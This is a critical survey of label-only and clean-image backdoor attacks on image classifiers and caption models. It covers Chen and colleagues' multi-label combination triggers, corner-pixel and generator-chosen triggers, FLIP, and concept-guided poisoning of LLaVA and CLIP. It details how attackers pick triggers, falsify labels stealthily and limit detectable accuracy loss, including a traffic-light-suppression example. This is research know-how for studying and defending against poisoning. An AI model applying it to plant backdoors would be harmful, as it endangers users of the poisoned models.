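Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, describe the green-car attack without federated learning. The attacker only labels green cars as frogs in the training set, and they write that the model's accuracy often barely changes because the feature is rare. They mainly present a defence, which they tested on 21 networks trained on six standard datasets, with two semantic backdoors for each dataset. The attack they describe is closer than the federated experiments to a direct test of whether changing labels is enough to plant a backdoor.

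Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* that a semantic backdoor is hard to plant just by publishing poisoned data, and they assume that the model's creator planted it. But they consider a different attack, in which the attacker adds pictures unrelated to the task to one of the classes. They reason that such pictures would look out of place, which doesn't apply to green cars in a collection of cars.

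Two 2025 papers apply the idea to models that connect pictures with text. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* ranks the training pictures by how strongly they show a chosen concept and uses the strongest ones to poison a classifier built on CLIP, a network that matches images to descriptions. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, by Shen, Lyu and colleagues, attacks models that write captions. A small classifier scores each training picture for a concept such as "dog", and the attacker inserts a fixed phrase into the captions of pictures that score above a cut-off. The attacker changes only the captions, which serve as labels. With one model, LLaVA, the phrase appeared in 100% of the outputs for images that should have triggered it on two standard caption datasets, and in 95.8% on another. CIDEr, a common measure of caption quality, fell by 7% to 14%.

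Those success rates owe something to the attacker's control of training. Shen and colleagues write the training objective as

average loss on clean examples + γ × average loss on poisoned examples,

with γ chosen by the attacker to stop the attack from failing at low poisoning rates. Because the formula averages the two groups separately, even γ = 1 gives the poisoned group as much weight as all the clean data together. At a poisoning rate of 1%, each altered caption counts 99 times as much as a clean one, whereas ordinary training would weight them equally. Even so, for the concept "uniform" on a different model, attack success was only 16.7% at a poisoning rate of 1%, and it rose to 60% at 2%. Somebody who could only write captions would probably do worse.

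*(A)iSpy* (2026) describes an attack from inside the training software. During only the last two passes over the data, malicious code rewrites the labels of one cluster of examples in the computer's memory, leaving the stored dataset unchanged. The paper reports that this redirects the cluster to the attacker's label almost perfectly, with little effect on other examples and no noticeable increase in training time. The attack changes only labels, but a labeller could not time it this way, because a labeller's false labels are in the data from the first pass.

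## Experiments that relabel images showing a combination of objects

In most of the experiments so far, the false label replaced the only label a picture had. Anyone who looked at a green car labeled as a bird could see the mistake. In multi-label data, each picture has a list of labels, so an attacker can falsify one and leave the rest correct. Chen and colleagues built their attack on this. They also removed most of the advantages that earlier experiments gave the attacker. Their attacker cannot choose which pictures go into the training set, as Wenger's team did, or add pictures to it, as Jagielski's team did.

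### Choosing the combination

The attacker is a labelling company that annotates a whole collection of images for the model's owner. It can count how often categories appear together before choosing a set of them, such as {person, car, traffic light}, as the trigger.

COCO, the largest dataset in the experiments, has 80 categories, so there are 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) possible combinations of them. Chen and colleagues narrow these down with three rules.

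1. Drop any set with more than a fixed number of categories. No COCO picture contains more than 18 categories and most contain only a few, so long sets rarely or never occur.
2. Keep only sets that appear in a suitable share of the pictures, between a lower and an upper limit.
3. From what is left, pick the set that would do the most harm in the model's intended use.

The first rule eliminates most of the possible sets. With a limit of three categories, only 85,400 remain, and a program can count them all.

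The second rule determines the poisoning rate. The attacker falsifies a label on every picture that contains the trigger, as Rong's team later required, so a set of objects that appears in 1.5% of the pictures gives a rate of 1.5%. A set that appears less often than the lower limit gives the network too few examples, and one that appears more often than the upper limit makes the owner more likely to notice the attack.

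The third rule requires human judgement. In a self-driving car, a model that overlooks traffic lights when people and cars are around is dangerous. A set of kitchen objects that appeared just as often would be just as easy to learn as a trigger but would harm nobody.

### What changes in the labels

A multi-label dataset stores each picture's labels as a row with a 1 or 0 for each category. Chen and colleagues illustrate their attacks with a street photograph that shows a pedestrian, a car, a traffic light, a bus and a handbag. The table gives the relevant part of the photograph's row, and the other 74 entries are 0 throughout.

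| Labels | person | car | traffic light | bus | handbag | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Object disappearing | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Object appearing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| Object misclassification | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

Whichever attack it chooses, the attacker makes the same change to every picture that contains the trigger and labels all the others truthfully.

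In the disappearing attack, the object whose label is removed is also part of the trigger. The training set contains many pictures of traffic lights with the correct label, but also pictures of traffic lights next to people and cars with that label missing. To fit both, the network has to learn to recognise a traffic light and then suppress the label when a person and a car are present. This is harder than learning that a patch means "frog", because no single feature of the picture determines the label.

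### Choosing which label to falsify

Chen and colleagues want the false labels to look plausible to someone who checks them. For the disappearing attack, they remove the label of the category least related to the rest of the trigger, because its absence is the least surprising. For the appearing attack, they add the label of the category most related to the trigger, because a label such as "truck" looks normal on a street scene.

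They measure how related a category is to the trigger by the conditional probability P(A | B), where A is the event that the category appears and B is the event that the trigger appears. This works for a category outside the trigger, such as a truck. The attacker takes all pictures that contain a person, a car and a traffic light and calculates the fraction that also contain a truck. But for a category inside the trigger, the formula always gives 1, since every picture with the trigger contains all its parts. They presumably mean the probability of one category in the trigger given the others.

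Suppose that out of every 100 pictures, 40 show a person, 15 show a car and 5 show both. (These numbers are invented.) Then

P(car | person) = 5/40 = 12.5%, and P(person | car) = 5/15 = 33%.

The car is the less expected of the two, so the attacker removes the label "car". This matches the paper's choice for the trigger {person, car}. For {person, car, traffic light}, the label removed was "traffic light".

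### Results on three collections

Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of network on each of three standard image collections. PASCAL VOC 2007 and VOC 2012 have about 10,000 and 11,000 pictures with 20 categories, and COCO has 122,000 pictures with 80. One network, ML-Decoder, uses attention to find the parts of a picture relevant to each category. The other, ML-GCN, is an older design that also takes in a graph of which categories tend to appear together.

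On the two VOC collections, the trigger was {person, car}, the attack aimed to make the model miss the car, and the poisoning rate was 5%. On COCO, the trigger was {person, car, traffic light}, the attack aimed to make the model miss the traffic light, and the poisoning rate was 1.5%, or about 1,200 training pictures. Each of the six cases compares a clean model trained on the true labels with a backdoored model trained on the falsified labels. In the table, a clean model's errors are the share of trigger pictures on which it makes the mistake the attacker wants, even though it was not poisoned.

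| Collection and network | mAP, clean | mAP, backdoored | Clean model's errors | Attack success, selected model | Attack success, highest in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007, ML-Decoder | 95.2 | 93.7 | 9.4% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| VOC 2007, ML-GCN | 90.8 | 89.9 | 23.6% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| VOC 2012, ML-Decoder | 95.0 | 93.5 | 10.4% | 85.5% | 91.9% |
| VOC 2012, ML-GCN | 90.1 | 89.2 | 27.8% | 85.0% | 98.0% |
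| COCO, ML-Decoder | 90.0 | 89.5 | 9.6% | 89.1% | 95.0% |
| COCO, ML-GCN | 82.6 | 82.3 | 36.6% | 96.1% | 98.2% |

On COCO, the clean ML-Decoder missed the traffic light in 9.6% of the trigger images, and the backdoored one missed it in 89.1% of those it was tested on. Mean average precision fell by half a point. This is good evidence that a labeller can plant a working backdoor in a full-sized, standard dataset without changing the images or the training process.

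The abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper reports a success rate of 98%, the figure for which they are usually cited. This is the highest rate reached at any point during training. An owner normally keeps the version of the model that scores best on held-out pictures, and Chen and colleagues imitate this by selecting the version with the highest mAP. Success rates for the selected versions range from 85.0% to 96.1%. The gap is widest for ML-GCN on VOC 2012, where success peaked at 98.0% but was 85.0% in the selected version. The selected versions give the fairer figure because the attacker doesn't control when training stops.

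However, the owner cannot avoid the backdoor by stopping training early. In a test with ML-Decoder on COCO, attack success levelled off at the same point in training as ordinary performance. The network was pretrained and reached an mAP of 80% after one pass over the data.

The attack success rate covers only the pictures that the clean model got right, while the clean model's error rate covers all pictures with the trigger, so subtracting one from the other is not valid. Out of 1,000 COCO pictures with the trigger, the clean ML-Decoder misses the light in 96. The backdoored model misses it in 89.1% of the remaining 904, or about 805. The clean ML-GCN misses the light in 366, and the backdoored one misses it in 96.1% of the remaining 634, or about 609.

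Although ML-GCN has the higher success rate, the backdoor changes its answer on fewer pictures. Chen and colleagues call ML-GCN the more vulnerable network. They suggest that its graph contains many more pictures with only a person and a car than pictures that also have a traffic light, which makes the network more likely to leave out the light. The same tendency might explain why the clean ML-GCN misses so many lights.

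Two separately trained clean networks would also disagree on some pictures, so a second clean ML-Decoder would probably miss a few of the 904 lights that the first one found. The paper doesn't measure this disagreement, but with a success rate near 90% it could hardly change the conclusion.

There is less evidence for the other two attacks. Chen and colleagues tried both on COCO with ML-Decoder. They added the label "truck" in the appearing attack, and replaced "traffic light" with "truck" in the misclassification attack. They show training curves and describe the results as satisfactory, but don't give final success rates. They put the trigger frequency at 1.4% here, but the appearing attack's poisoning rate is somewhat lower because some street scenes already contain a truck and need no false label.

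### Why shorter combinations work better

To test how the number of categories in a trigger affects the attack, Chen and colleagues chose five triggers from COCO with two to six categories. They poisoned 280 images for each trigger, about 0.35% of the training set, and trained an ML-Decoder on each poisoned dataset. Attack success fell as the number of categories increased.

Their explanation is that pictures with only part of the combination keep their true labels. With {person, car, traffic light}, a picture of a light and a car but no person still carries the label "traffic light", and so does a picture of a light on an empty road. During training these pictures push the network towards reporting the light. If a trigger has n categories including the target, the number of smaller sets that still contain the target is

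2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1.

There is one such set for two categories, three for three categories, and 31 for six. The attacker cannot relabel these pictures too, because the rule would then become "never report a traffic light", and the owner would quickly notice.

Here every picture with the trigger has the false label, unlike in the contradiction discussed earlier, where some kept their true labels. A perfect learner could therefore choose the right label by checking whether all the objects are present. A real network may do this less reliably, because one distant pedestrian can be the only difference between a street scene with the trigger and one without it.

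The experiment supports the explanation without quite proving it. There was only one trigger of each length, so the five triggers differed in their objects as well as their length. Pictures with six categories are also crowded, and their objects tend to be small and hard to recognise, which could itself lower attack success.

A second test used five triggers of the same length that appeared in different numbers of pictures. Attack success rose smoothly with the poisoning rate, while mAP stayed steady. Chen and colleagues concluded that a poisoning rate of 1.5% was enough and chose the COCO trigger described above.

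Chen and colleagues do not establish whether the network learns the exact combination of objects. They write that the model behaves normally on any picture that lacks one of the trigger categories, but they do not report separate results for pictures that contain only some of them. A network could reach 89% success by learning that busy streets have no traffic lights, and it would then also miss lights on a busy street with cars and no pedestrians. Testing this would require measuring how often the backdoored model and a clean model miss lights when only a person or only a car is present. A looser rule would matter to both the attacker and the owner, because the backdoor would activate more often and be easier to discover.

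### Pasted televisions and news stories

Relabelling alone requires a trigger that already occurs in the collection, so Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who could add pictures. They took the 231 pictures in VOC 2012 that show only a car and the 83 that show only a television or monitor. They pasted a screen into the top left corner of each car picture, at one ninth of the picture's size, and labelled the result as a screen with no car. At a poisoning rate of 4%, the model missed the car in 91.8% of validation pictures made in the same way.

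This is no longer a clean-image attack, and its trigger may not even be a combination of objects. The screen always appears in the same corner at the same size, so a network could learn that a pasted rectangle in the top left means no car, much as it learns a stamp in BadNets. A test with screens at other places and sizes, or with photographs of a real screen next to a real car, would have shown whether the network reacts to the objects themselves. The result doesn't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker who can add pictures may use any combination as a trigger.

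The other extension still changes only labels, but applies the attack to text. The Reuters collection RCV1 contains over 800,000 news stories, each filed under one or more of 103 topics. The trigger was the set of topic codes M141, M14 and MCAT, and the attacker removed MCAT from the labels. With 5% of the stories poisoned, the attack success rate was 91.6%.

The Reuters topics form a tree, and these three codes lie on one branch. M141 (soft commodities) belongs to M14 (commodity markets), which belongs to MCAT (markets). A story with the first code should therefore have the other two, so the "combination" amounts to one topic. The network had to learn to leave out the general label for stories about soft commodities. This confirms that false labels on one recognisable group can plant a rule in a text classifier, but it provides little evidence about combinations. The attack would also be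 easy to catch here, since a program can flag any story filed under a topic without its parent topic.

### The cost to one category

Chen and colleagues report that mAP falls by only 0.3 to 1.5 points, and argue that the owner can therefore hardly detect the backdoor by checking the model's performance. But mAP is an average over all categories, and the attack falsifies labels in only one or two. If the other categories are unaffected, a 1.5-point drop in mAP over 20 categories means a 30-point drop in a single category, and a half-point drop over COCO's 80 categories means a 40-point drop in one. The paper gives no results by category, so the loss could be small and even, or very large and concentrated in the target.

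Xu and colleagues later measured the loss for the affected category directly when they compared the attack with their own. They ran the official code on both VOC collections at a poisoning rate of about 5%. The attack's success depended heavily on the combination of objects, so they tried every combination that appears in 4% to 6% of the pictures and averaged the results, as they explain in the extended version of their paper. The table gives means and standard deviations. The source class is the category whose labels the attacker falsifies.

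| | VOC 2007: attack by Chen and colleagues | VOC 2007: attack by Xu and colleagues | VOC 2012: attack by Chen and colleagues | VOC 2012: attack by Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 87.5 ± 14.2% | 67.5 ± 7.2% | 85.2 ± 13.0% | 70.1 ± 8.5% |
| mAP, all categories | 91.8 ± 1.1 | 93.9 ± 0.3 | 91.3 ± 1.4 | 93.7 ± 0.4 |
| Average precision, source class | 74.8 ± 3.1 | 93.5 ± 0.3 | 72.6 ± 4.9 | 93.4 ± 0.3 |

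The average attack success rates of 87.5% and 85.2% are almost the same as the 88.1% and 85.5% that Chen and colleagues report for ML-Decoder, so an independent team has reproduced the central result. However, success varies between combinations, with a standard deviation of 13 or 14 points, and some combinations of suitable frequency do much worse than {person, car}, the only one in the original VOC experiments.

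Overall mAP was about 2 points lower with this attack than with the rival attack, and the source class scored 19 to 21 points lower. Xu and colleagues conclude that these losses make this attack less stealthy. They had an interest in that conclusion, because the rival attack is their own. It relabels pictures that share a feature chosen by a network, and it barely affects the source class. Their table also has no row for a clean model. The rival attack may itself lower scores a little, so the loss compared with a clean model is probably slightly larger.

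One should expect a loss of about this size. In the invented example, 15 of every 100 pictures show a car and 5 of those also show a person, so a third of all car pictures have the trigger. If the backdoor works on 88% of them, the model misses the car in about 29% of car pictures. Average precision is computed by finding, for each car picture, the share of pictures ranked at least as high that really show a car, and then averaging these shares. If the clean score is 95, the 71% of car pictures unaffected by the backdoor still score about 95 each, and the rest score very little. The average precision is then about 76 if the model scatters the missed pictures at random among those without cars, and about 72 if it ranks them all last.

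In general, the damage to the target category depends on

share of its pictures affected = (trigger frequency ÷ frequency of the target category) × attack success rate.

When the trigger combines two categories, the rule for choosing the target makes this worse because it removes the less expected category, which is always the rarer one. In the example, removing "car" falsifies a third of the car labels, while removing "person" would falsify an eighth of the person labels. The removal that looks more natural to somebody checking individual pictures therefore does more damage to the category's score.

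A loss of 20 points in one of 20 categories lowers mAP by only one point, about half of the 2-point gap. The rest must come from other categories, possibly because the network learned a looser rule than the attacker intended and makes extra mistakes there. The original results also show some sign of a wider effect. On VOC 2007 with ML-Decoder, the share of objects present that the model reports fell from 92.4% to 87.8%, although mAP fell by only 1.5 points. COCO shows no such drop.

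Chen and colleagues do not say whether their clean test pictures include any that contain the trigger. If they left those pictures out, the mAP figures omit the errors the backdoor is designed to cause, and the true drop in accuracy is larger than the table shows.

The claim of stealth therefore holds for an owner who looks only at the overall score and has no clean model for comparison. It is much weaker for an owner who checks the score for each category, which published VOC results usually include. A source-class score of about 75 in a model that averages above 91 is low enough to prompt a closer look, and anybody who opened the pictures with missed cars would soon notice the people in them. The low score could still have an innocent explanation, since some categories are harder than others, and a drop is harder to spot among COCO's 80 categories than among VOC's 20. Xu and colleagues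 did not repeat the COCO experiment, so it is unknown how far the score for traffic lights fell.

An attacker could reduce the damage by choosing a target category that mostly appears without the rest of the trigger. If the trigger appears in 1% of pictures and the target category in 20%, one in twenty of that category's labels is false, and its average precision falls by at most about 5 points. But the lower poisoning rate would probably make the backdoor less reliable, since attack success on COCO rose with the poisoning rate.

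### Other attempts to reproduce the attack

Jha and colleagues adapted the attack as a baseline for FLIP, their label-only attack with an artificial trigger. FLIP reached 99.4% success with 1,000 false labels on CIFAR-10, and the adapted attack could not get close to that without a large loss of accuracy. This is not a fair test of the original attack, because each CIFAR-10 picture shows one object and carries one label, so there are no combinations to use, and the test pictures contained an artificial wave pattern. Jha and colleagues attribute the weak result to the attack's design for multi-label tasks.

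Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024) came closer to a replication in *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification*. They propose a defence that resets and retrains part of a suspicious model, and report that it works against clean-image attacks on multi-label classifiers for two benchmark datasets. A defence can only show an effect if the attack worked first, so they presumably planted working backdoors of this kind. This support is indirect, and the measurements on VOC by Xu and colleagues remain the best independent check.

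## Experiments with image features chosen by algorithm

When each picture has only one label, an attacker cannot use a combination of categories as the trigger, and searching by hand for an unusual feature may turn up only a few dozen pictures. A program can instead score every picture and relabel as many of the highest-scoring ones as the attacker wants, but a person may not be able to say what those pictures have in common.

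### A weighted sum of corner pixels

Rong and colleagues score a picture using only a small square in its bottom right corner. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and the square is three by three. The attacker gives each of the nine positions a weight, and the score is

g(X) = K · X_red + K · X_green + K · X_blue,

where K is the grid of weights, X_red is the red part of the corner square, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the 2,500 training pictures with the highest scores get the target label, which is "frog" in these experiments, and the lowest score among them is the cut-off.

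The second test collection was MNIST, which has 60,000 small grey pictures of handwritten digits. The bottom right corner of a digit picture is usually blank, so the team enlarged the square to 16 by 16 pixels. The larger square covers about a third of the picture and includes part of the digit, so the trigger isn't clearly separate from the shapes the network has to recognise.

Instead of waiting for a suitable picture, an attacker can edit one. The smallest edit that raises the score by a given amount adds a multiple of K to the corner in each colour channel. The team aims for the median score of the relabelled pictures, so that the edited picture scores well above the cut-off, and caps the total size of the change. On CIFAR-10 the cap allows an average change of roughly 12 brightness levels out of 255 at each corner pixel, assuming the usual way of normalising pixel values. The team found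 edited and original pictures hard to tell apart by eye.

The choice of weights affects how far a capped edit can go. If scores vary widely from picture to picture, an average picture is a long way from the cut-off. Rong and colleagues therefore measure

φ = (standard deviation of the scores) ÷ (length of K),

where the length of K is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A smaller φ means that a small edit covers more of the distance. If all pixel values varied independently, φ would be the same for any weights, so the first version of the attack draws them at random from a normal distribution. Real pixels are not independent, because neighbouring ones tend to look alike. The second version starts with random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent to make φ smaller. In effect it looks for the pattern that varies least among the corners of real pictures, which in photographs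 is probably some contrast between neighbouring pixels.

### Natural and edited success

The table gives results for random weights at a 5% poisoning rate. ResNet-20 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture. SimpleViT is a transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and compares them. For each network, the team reports attack success at the point in training when clean accuracy was highest. Before training, attack success and clean accuracy were both about 10%, the level of a random guess among ten classes.

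| Collection and network | Natural success rate | Edited success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two-layer network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, SimpleViT | 62.7% | 39.1% |

ResNet-20 gave the attacker's label to nine in ten unedited test images that had the feature. The attacker changed only training labels and did not know the network's architecture, and the network was trained normally on a full-sized dataset. This result is the best evidence in this group of studies that a clean-image attack with a natural trigger can work on single-label images.

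The edited rate is much lower, and a rough calculation suggests why. In many photographs the nine corner pixels are about equally bright, so the score is close to three times that brightness multiplied by the sum of the weights. For nine random weights, the sum typically has a magnitude of about 2, and the length of K is about 3. Scores then have a standard deviation of about 6, and the largest allowed edit raises a score by about 5. An average picture would have to rise by about 10 to reach the top 5%. On this estimate, many edited pictures still lack the feature that would lead the network to classify them as frogs. The calculation also fits the results at a poisoning rate of 2%, where the cut-off is stricter and so further from the average picture. Most edited pictures failed at that rate, while the natural rate was still high.

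If the estimate is right, a random set of weights often amounts to checking whether the corner is very bright or very dark. A person could describe such a trigger and create it when taking a photograph.

On MNIST, the attack succeeds more often on edited images than on images that naturally have the feature. This may be because the edits are meant to move images to the middle of the relabelled group, while many natural examples fall just past the cut-off, close to training images that fall short of it and whose correct labels contradict the backdoor rule.

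For ResNet-20, learned weights raised the attack's success rate on edited pictures and lowered it on natural ones. The team thinks this is because the learned pattern is more complicated, so the network captures it less precisely, but a small edit is enough to produce it. Learned weights had a larger advantage on edited pictures when the team halved the maximum edit size. An attacker therefore has to choose between a feature that varies a lot among real pictures, which a network learns easily, and one that varies little, which a small edit can add.

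Xu and colleagues call this attack ineffective because it achieves less than 50% success on CIFAR-10. They are citing the 48.2% success rate on edited images and leaving out the 89.9% rate on natural images, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who never edits images. No code had been released, so they could only plot the published numbers. No one has independently replicated either rate.

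### The accuracy loss and the effect of augmentation

Rong and colleagues show clean accuracy only as curves and describe the drop as "quite slight". The earlier estimate for ResNet-20 was a drop of about 4 points. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the drop could be at most 1.8 points. Clean accuracy should therefore fall by at least 2 points between the lowest and highest poisoning rates in their experiment, unless the backdoored network does better on other images.

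The same estimate gives a loss of about 2.7 points on MNIST. Even simple networks get about 98% of MNIST digits right, so the error rate would more than double. "Quite slight" may fairly describe how such a curve looks on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, but it is a less fair description of the loss on MNIST.

The relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures came from a mixture of classes, with trucks somewhat over-represented, and the team concludes that defenders would find the false labels extremely hard to notice. An even mixture spreads the accuracy loss over the classes, but it doesn't hide the false labels from someone who looks at the pictures, because 2,250 of those labelled "frog" would show something else, alongside 5,000 real frogs.

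Their main caveat is that complicated data augmentation, which alters training pictures at random so that a network does not rely on incidental details, may severely disrupt the trigger and weaken the attack. They leave this to future work. Even simple augmentation could be a problem for this trigger. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 mirrors half of the pictures and shifts each one by up to four pixels. Mirroring moves the bottom right corner to the bottom left, and a shift of three pixels can push a three-pixel square out of the picture. The false label would then often accompany a picture whose trigger is in the wrong place or missing. A trigger that amounts to a bright corner might partly survive, since nearby pixels are usually bright too, but a learned pattern of fine contrasts probably would not. The paper's training settings list no augmentation, so its success rates apply to owners who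 train without it.

### Training a network to find the trigger

Xu and colleagues build their attack, GCB (Generative Clean-Image Backdoors), on the three-network search outlined earlier. For each training picture x with true class y, the procedure draws a random value c, which is 1 with a small probability equal to the intended poisoning rate and 0 otherwise. The generator G turns x, y and c into a redrawn picture x̂. The discriminator D estimates whether a picture of a given class is real, which pushes G to make its redrawn pictures look real. The recogniser Q estimates c from x̂ and y.

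The three networks train together on the objective

average of log D(x, y) + average of log(1 − D(x̂, y)) − λ × average of log Q(c | x̂, y).

The discriminator is trained to make this quantity large by telling real pictures from redrawn ones. The generator and the recogniser are trained to make it small, which requires redrawn pictures that pass as real and a recogniser that can recover c. The number λ, 0.25 for CIFAR-10, sets the balance between these two aims.

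If training works perfectly, the redrawn pictures as a whole have the same distribution as the real ones. Redrawn pictures with c = 1 can then show only what real pictures show, and because c is rarely 1, they correspond to a small fraction of the real ones. Actual training only approximates this.

After training, which takes at most two hours on one Nvidia A100 processor, the attacker runs the recogniser on the real pictures. Each picture outside the target class gets the score

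s(x, y) = Q(c = 1 | x, y) − Q(c = 0 | x, y),

and the attacker relabels the top scorers. The recogniser has only ever trained on redrawn pictures, so its scores are useful to the extent that those resemble real ones. The owner then trains a model on the untouched pictures and the altered labels. To set off the backdoor, the attacker runs a picture through the generator with c fixed at 1.

The resulting trigger is mostly based on colour, sometimes combined with position or contrast. On MNIST it was the thickness of the pen strokes, and on a collection of celebrity faces it was the background colour. The attacker has little control over which feature becomes the trigger. When the team changed the generator's learning rate, which sets the size of its training steps, one setting produced a frame around the picture as the trigger, while others produced particular colours.

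### Results with fewer than 500 false labels

The table gives the attack success rate for the full method and for three versions that each lack one part. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10. The percentages are shares of the images outside the target class, and the numbers of false labels are calculated from them.

| Version of the attack | CIFAR-10, 1% (450 labels) | CIFAR-10, 0.5% (225) | CIFAR-10, 0.1% (45) | CIFAR-100, 1% (495) | CIFAR-100, 0.5% (about 248) | CIFAR-100, 0.1% (about 50) |
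|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.7 | 92.1 | 45.9 |
| Without true classes | 98.9 | 93.1 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 68.4 | 34.6 |
| Without the recogniser's objective | 42.9 | 11.4 | 2.9 | 28.7 | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| Without the discriminator | 9.0 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack reached a 98.5% success rate with 45 false labels among 50,000, about one-fiftieth as many as the corner-pixel attack used. A similar number of false labels on CIFAR-100 gave less than half that success rate.

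The paper gives two success rates for CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 97.9% in the introduction and 100.0% in the table of ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time). The 100.0% figure fits better with the other results. Success was 98.5% with a fifth as many false labels and 100% at a poisoning rate of 1%, a result repeated in several other tables, so a rate of 97.9% would mean that success fell and then rose as more labels were changed. The lower figure could still come from a different run or an average over several, but the paper does not explain the difference. Either figure would show that the attack works.

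The clean accuracy is less certain. The paper claims a drop of less than half a point on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it reports clean accuracy of 92.6% on CIFAR-10 and about 70.1% on CIFAR-100. Models trained on clean data for another of its experiments reached 93.9% and 71.0%, so the loss is about 1.3 points and 0.9 points. Pictures with the trigger can account for at most 0.9 points of the CIFAR-10 loss. The rest may come from differences between the two training set-ups, and the claimed loss may refer to lower poisoning rates, for which the paper plots accuracy without giving figures. The loss is still well below the 4 points estimated for the corner-pixel attack.

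The result also holds for other networks and tasks. Across four network designs and four image collections, the attack's success rate averaged more than 96% with 1% of the training examples poisoned. The victim's network learned the backdoor in four passes over the data, compared with 11 for a backdoor planted with a BadNets stamp. Xu and colleagues also attacked a model that outputs the hue, saturation and brightness of a picture instead of a class. At the same poisoning rate, the error relative to the attacker's chosen output fell from 0.296 to 0.029, while the error on clean pictures rose only from 0.0128 to 0.0141. The trigger was a border around the picture, a natural feature that people can easily name, chosen because many pictures in the collection have one.

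### What the ablations test

Without the discriminator, the generator only had to keep its changes to each pixel within a fixed limit. It learned to make changes that the recogniser could detect but that apparently did not affect the victim's network, and the attack's success rate fell below 10%. It therefore seems essential that redrawn pictures look real, probably because the victim's network learns the trigger only from real pictures.

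To test what the recogniser contributes, Xu and colleagues removed its objective and chose the trigger by hand. They relabelled the darkest 1% of pictures and trained the generator to make pictures dark in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 42.9% with 1% of the pictures relabelled and 2.9% with 0.1%. In the published paper, they concluded that manually designed triggers are ineffective. In the 2026 revision, they withdrew that conclusion and limited the finding to this trigger and selection rule.

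The narrower reading is correct. Darkness is a matter of degree, so images that just miss the cut-off make it a weaker trigger. A feature like the striped wall in the federated experiments would avoid this problem. Still, this is one of the few tests, at a poisoning rate as low as 1%, of a trigger that a person could name, and the attack worked less than half the time.

Removing the true classes reduces the attack's success least, leaving it at 98.9% on CIFAR-10 at the highest rate, but the generator then tended to turn every picture into much the same image, resembling a single class. The team checked for this by redrawing all the training and test pictures, keeping the original labels, and training a new network on them. It reached 14.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, barely better than guessing. The redrawn pictures had lost most of the content that identified their original class, so the success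 rate alone overstates what this version achieves.

With the true classes included, the same test gave 91.2% on CIFAR-10 and 67.4% on CIFAR-100, close to the accuracy on ordinary pictures. This is encouraging for the attacker but not conclusive, because the generator receives the true class as an input. It could add a faint mark of the class to the picture, and a network trained on redrawn pictures could learn to classify by that mark. A stricter test would have people, or a clean model trained on ordinary photographs, classify the redrawn pictures.

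### Redrawing pictures at use

Every classification success rate that Xu and colleagues report comes from test pictures that the generator has redrawn, so the attacker still has to edit an image to use the backdoor. The published paper says that the attacker can put any image into the generator, but the revision adds that the attacker must also supply the picture's true class. The experiments always used the correct class, and the team did not test one that the attacker had estimated. Supplying the class is a small burden for a deliberate attacker, who can see what a photograph shows. Having to redraw the picture does rule out triggering the backdoor by placing something in front of a camera, unless the attacker can alter the picture before it reaches the model.

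The paper does not report the natural success rate, which is the attack's success rate on unedited test pictures that score above the recogniser's cut-off. The attack success bound described earlier cannot be used to infer this rate, because a 100% success rate on redrawn pictures is compatible with any miss rate on natural ones.

There is some reason to expect natural success to be lower. Xu and colleagues describe an asymmetric trigger, with fairly weak features in the relabelled training pictures and stronger ones in the redrawn test pictures. Their training curves show that the model was slower to give the target label to the relabelled pictures than to the redrawn ones. The model may therefore have learned a general direction, such as "more of this colour", and respond most strongly to pictures further along it than any in the training set. This is useful for an attacker who redraws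 pictures, but the published figures give little indication of how often pictures that have not been redrawn would trigger the backdoor. That rate would have been easy to measure, since the recogniser can score the test pictures exactly as it scored the training pictures.

### Labels chosen to suit an artificial trigger

Both of these attacks use a trigger already present in the pictures. Jha and colleagues instead choose the trigger first, usually a faint wave that changes a picture by at most about 6 of 255 brightness levels. Their attack, FLIP, then chooses the false labels in three steps.

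1. The attacker trains an ordinary backdoored network, the "expert", on data that includes trucks with the wave added and the target label. This network never leaves the attacker's computer. The attacker saves its internal numbers, or parameters, at many points along the way.
2. The attacker then searches for labels that would push a network in the same direction using clean pictures only. From a saved point θ, one training step on the marked pictures leads to θ′, and one step on the clean pictures with adjustable labels leads to φ′. The attacker changes the labels to reduce the ratio ‖θ′ − φ′‖² ÷ ‖θ′ − θ‖². The labels at this stage are "soft", meaning that a picture can be 70% truck and 30% deer.
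3. Real labels have to be one class or another. The attacker scores each picture by how strongly its soft label favours a wrong class over the true one, then gives the top scorers that wrong class as their label.

If the ratio were zero at every step, a network trained on clean pictures with the soft labels would end up identical to the expert, including its backdoor. In practice the match is imperfect, and rounding the labels makes the match worse. The team used 50 experts, although a single expert worked nearly as well.

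The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-32, for an attacker who knows which network the owner will use. Success is how often the model assigns the target label to truck images with the wave added.

| False labels | Share of the training set | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 92.4% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 92.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 92.1% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
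| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 89.9% |

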